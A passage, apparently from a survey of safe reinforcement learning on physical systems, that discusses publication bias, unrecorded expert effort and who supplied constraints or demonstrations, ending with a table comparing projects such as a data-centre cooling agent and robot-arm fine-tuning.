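The published cases show that experts can sometimes supply this knowledge, but they don't show how often, because failed projects rarely lead to publications. Suppose 20 companies ask their facility managers for constraints, 15 give up because the rules keep contradicting each other, and the other five succeed and publish their results. A reader will find only the five successes.

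Researchers also tend to choose tasks that suit their method, and they have good reason to leave out dangerous comparisons. Padalkar did not run the real arm without a template, because simulations predicted too many collisions. The weather and equipment changed too much over three months for Luo and colleagues to test the effect of removing individual pieces of knowledge, so nobody knows whether their agent would have done as well with half of its 83 constraints.

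The effort is even harder to judge, because a robot logs the length of each demonstration automatically but few people record how long they spend discussing a constraint. Luo and colleagues call the work on constraints time-consuming but don't say how many hours it took. A comparison of published figures could therefore include two hours for demonstrations and leave out the time spent on constraints.

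In most of these cases, the experts were also the researchers and knew what their algorithm needed. For example, researchers chose the kernel for Berkenkamp's drone and wrote the formulas for ATACOM's robot arm. The cooling project is the main exception, and it also has the most detailed account of experts struggling to say what they knew.

| Project | Who supplied the knowledge | What they supplied | Effort on record | What was hardest to specify |
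|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling (Luo and colleagues) | Facility managers, Trane and the developers | 83 constraints, a fallback policy, rules for the chillers, expected responses | "Time consuming", no hours | A complete list of constraints |
| Pouring and inserting (Padalkar) | Researchers, and people who guided the arm | Phases, limits on movement, measures of progress, demonstrations | "Cumbersome", no hours | Contact forces |
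| Arm, walking robot and race car (As and colleagues) | Researchers | Simulators and pretrained policies | Over 100 runs on real robots | Contact, tyre friction and camera images |
| Handling objects (*RL-100*, *Beyond Action Residuals*, *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs*) | People who demonstrated the tasks | About 100 to 200 demonstrations per task, and in one project also takeovers | 1 to 2.5 hours of demonstrations per task in two of the projects | Fine control during contact |
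| Leo (Koryakovskiy) | Researcher | Physical assumptions, a curriculum, an approximate model, a nominal controller | No hours | Friction and impacts |
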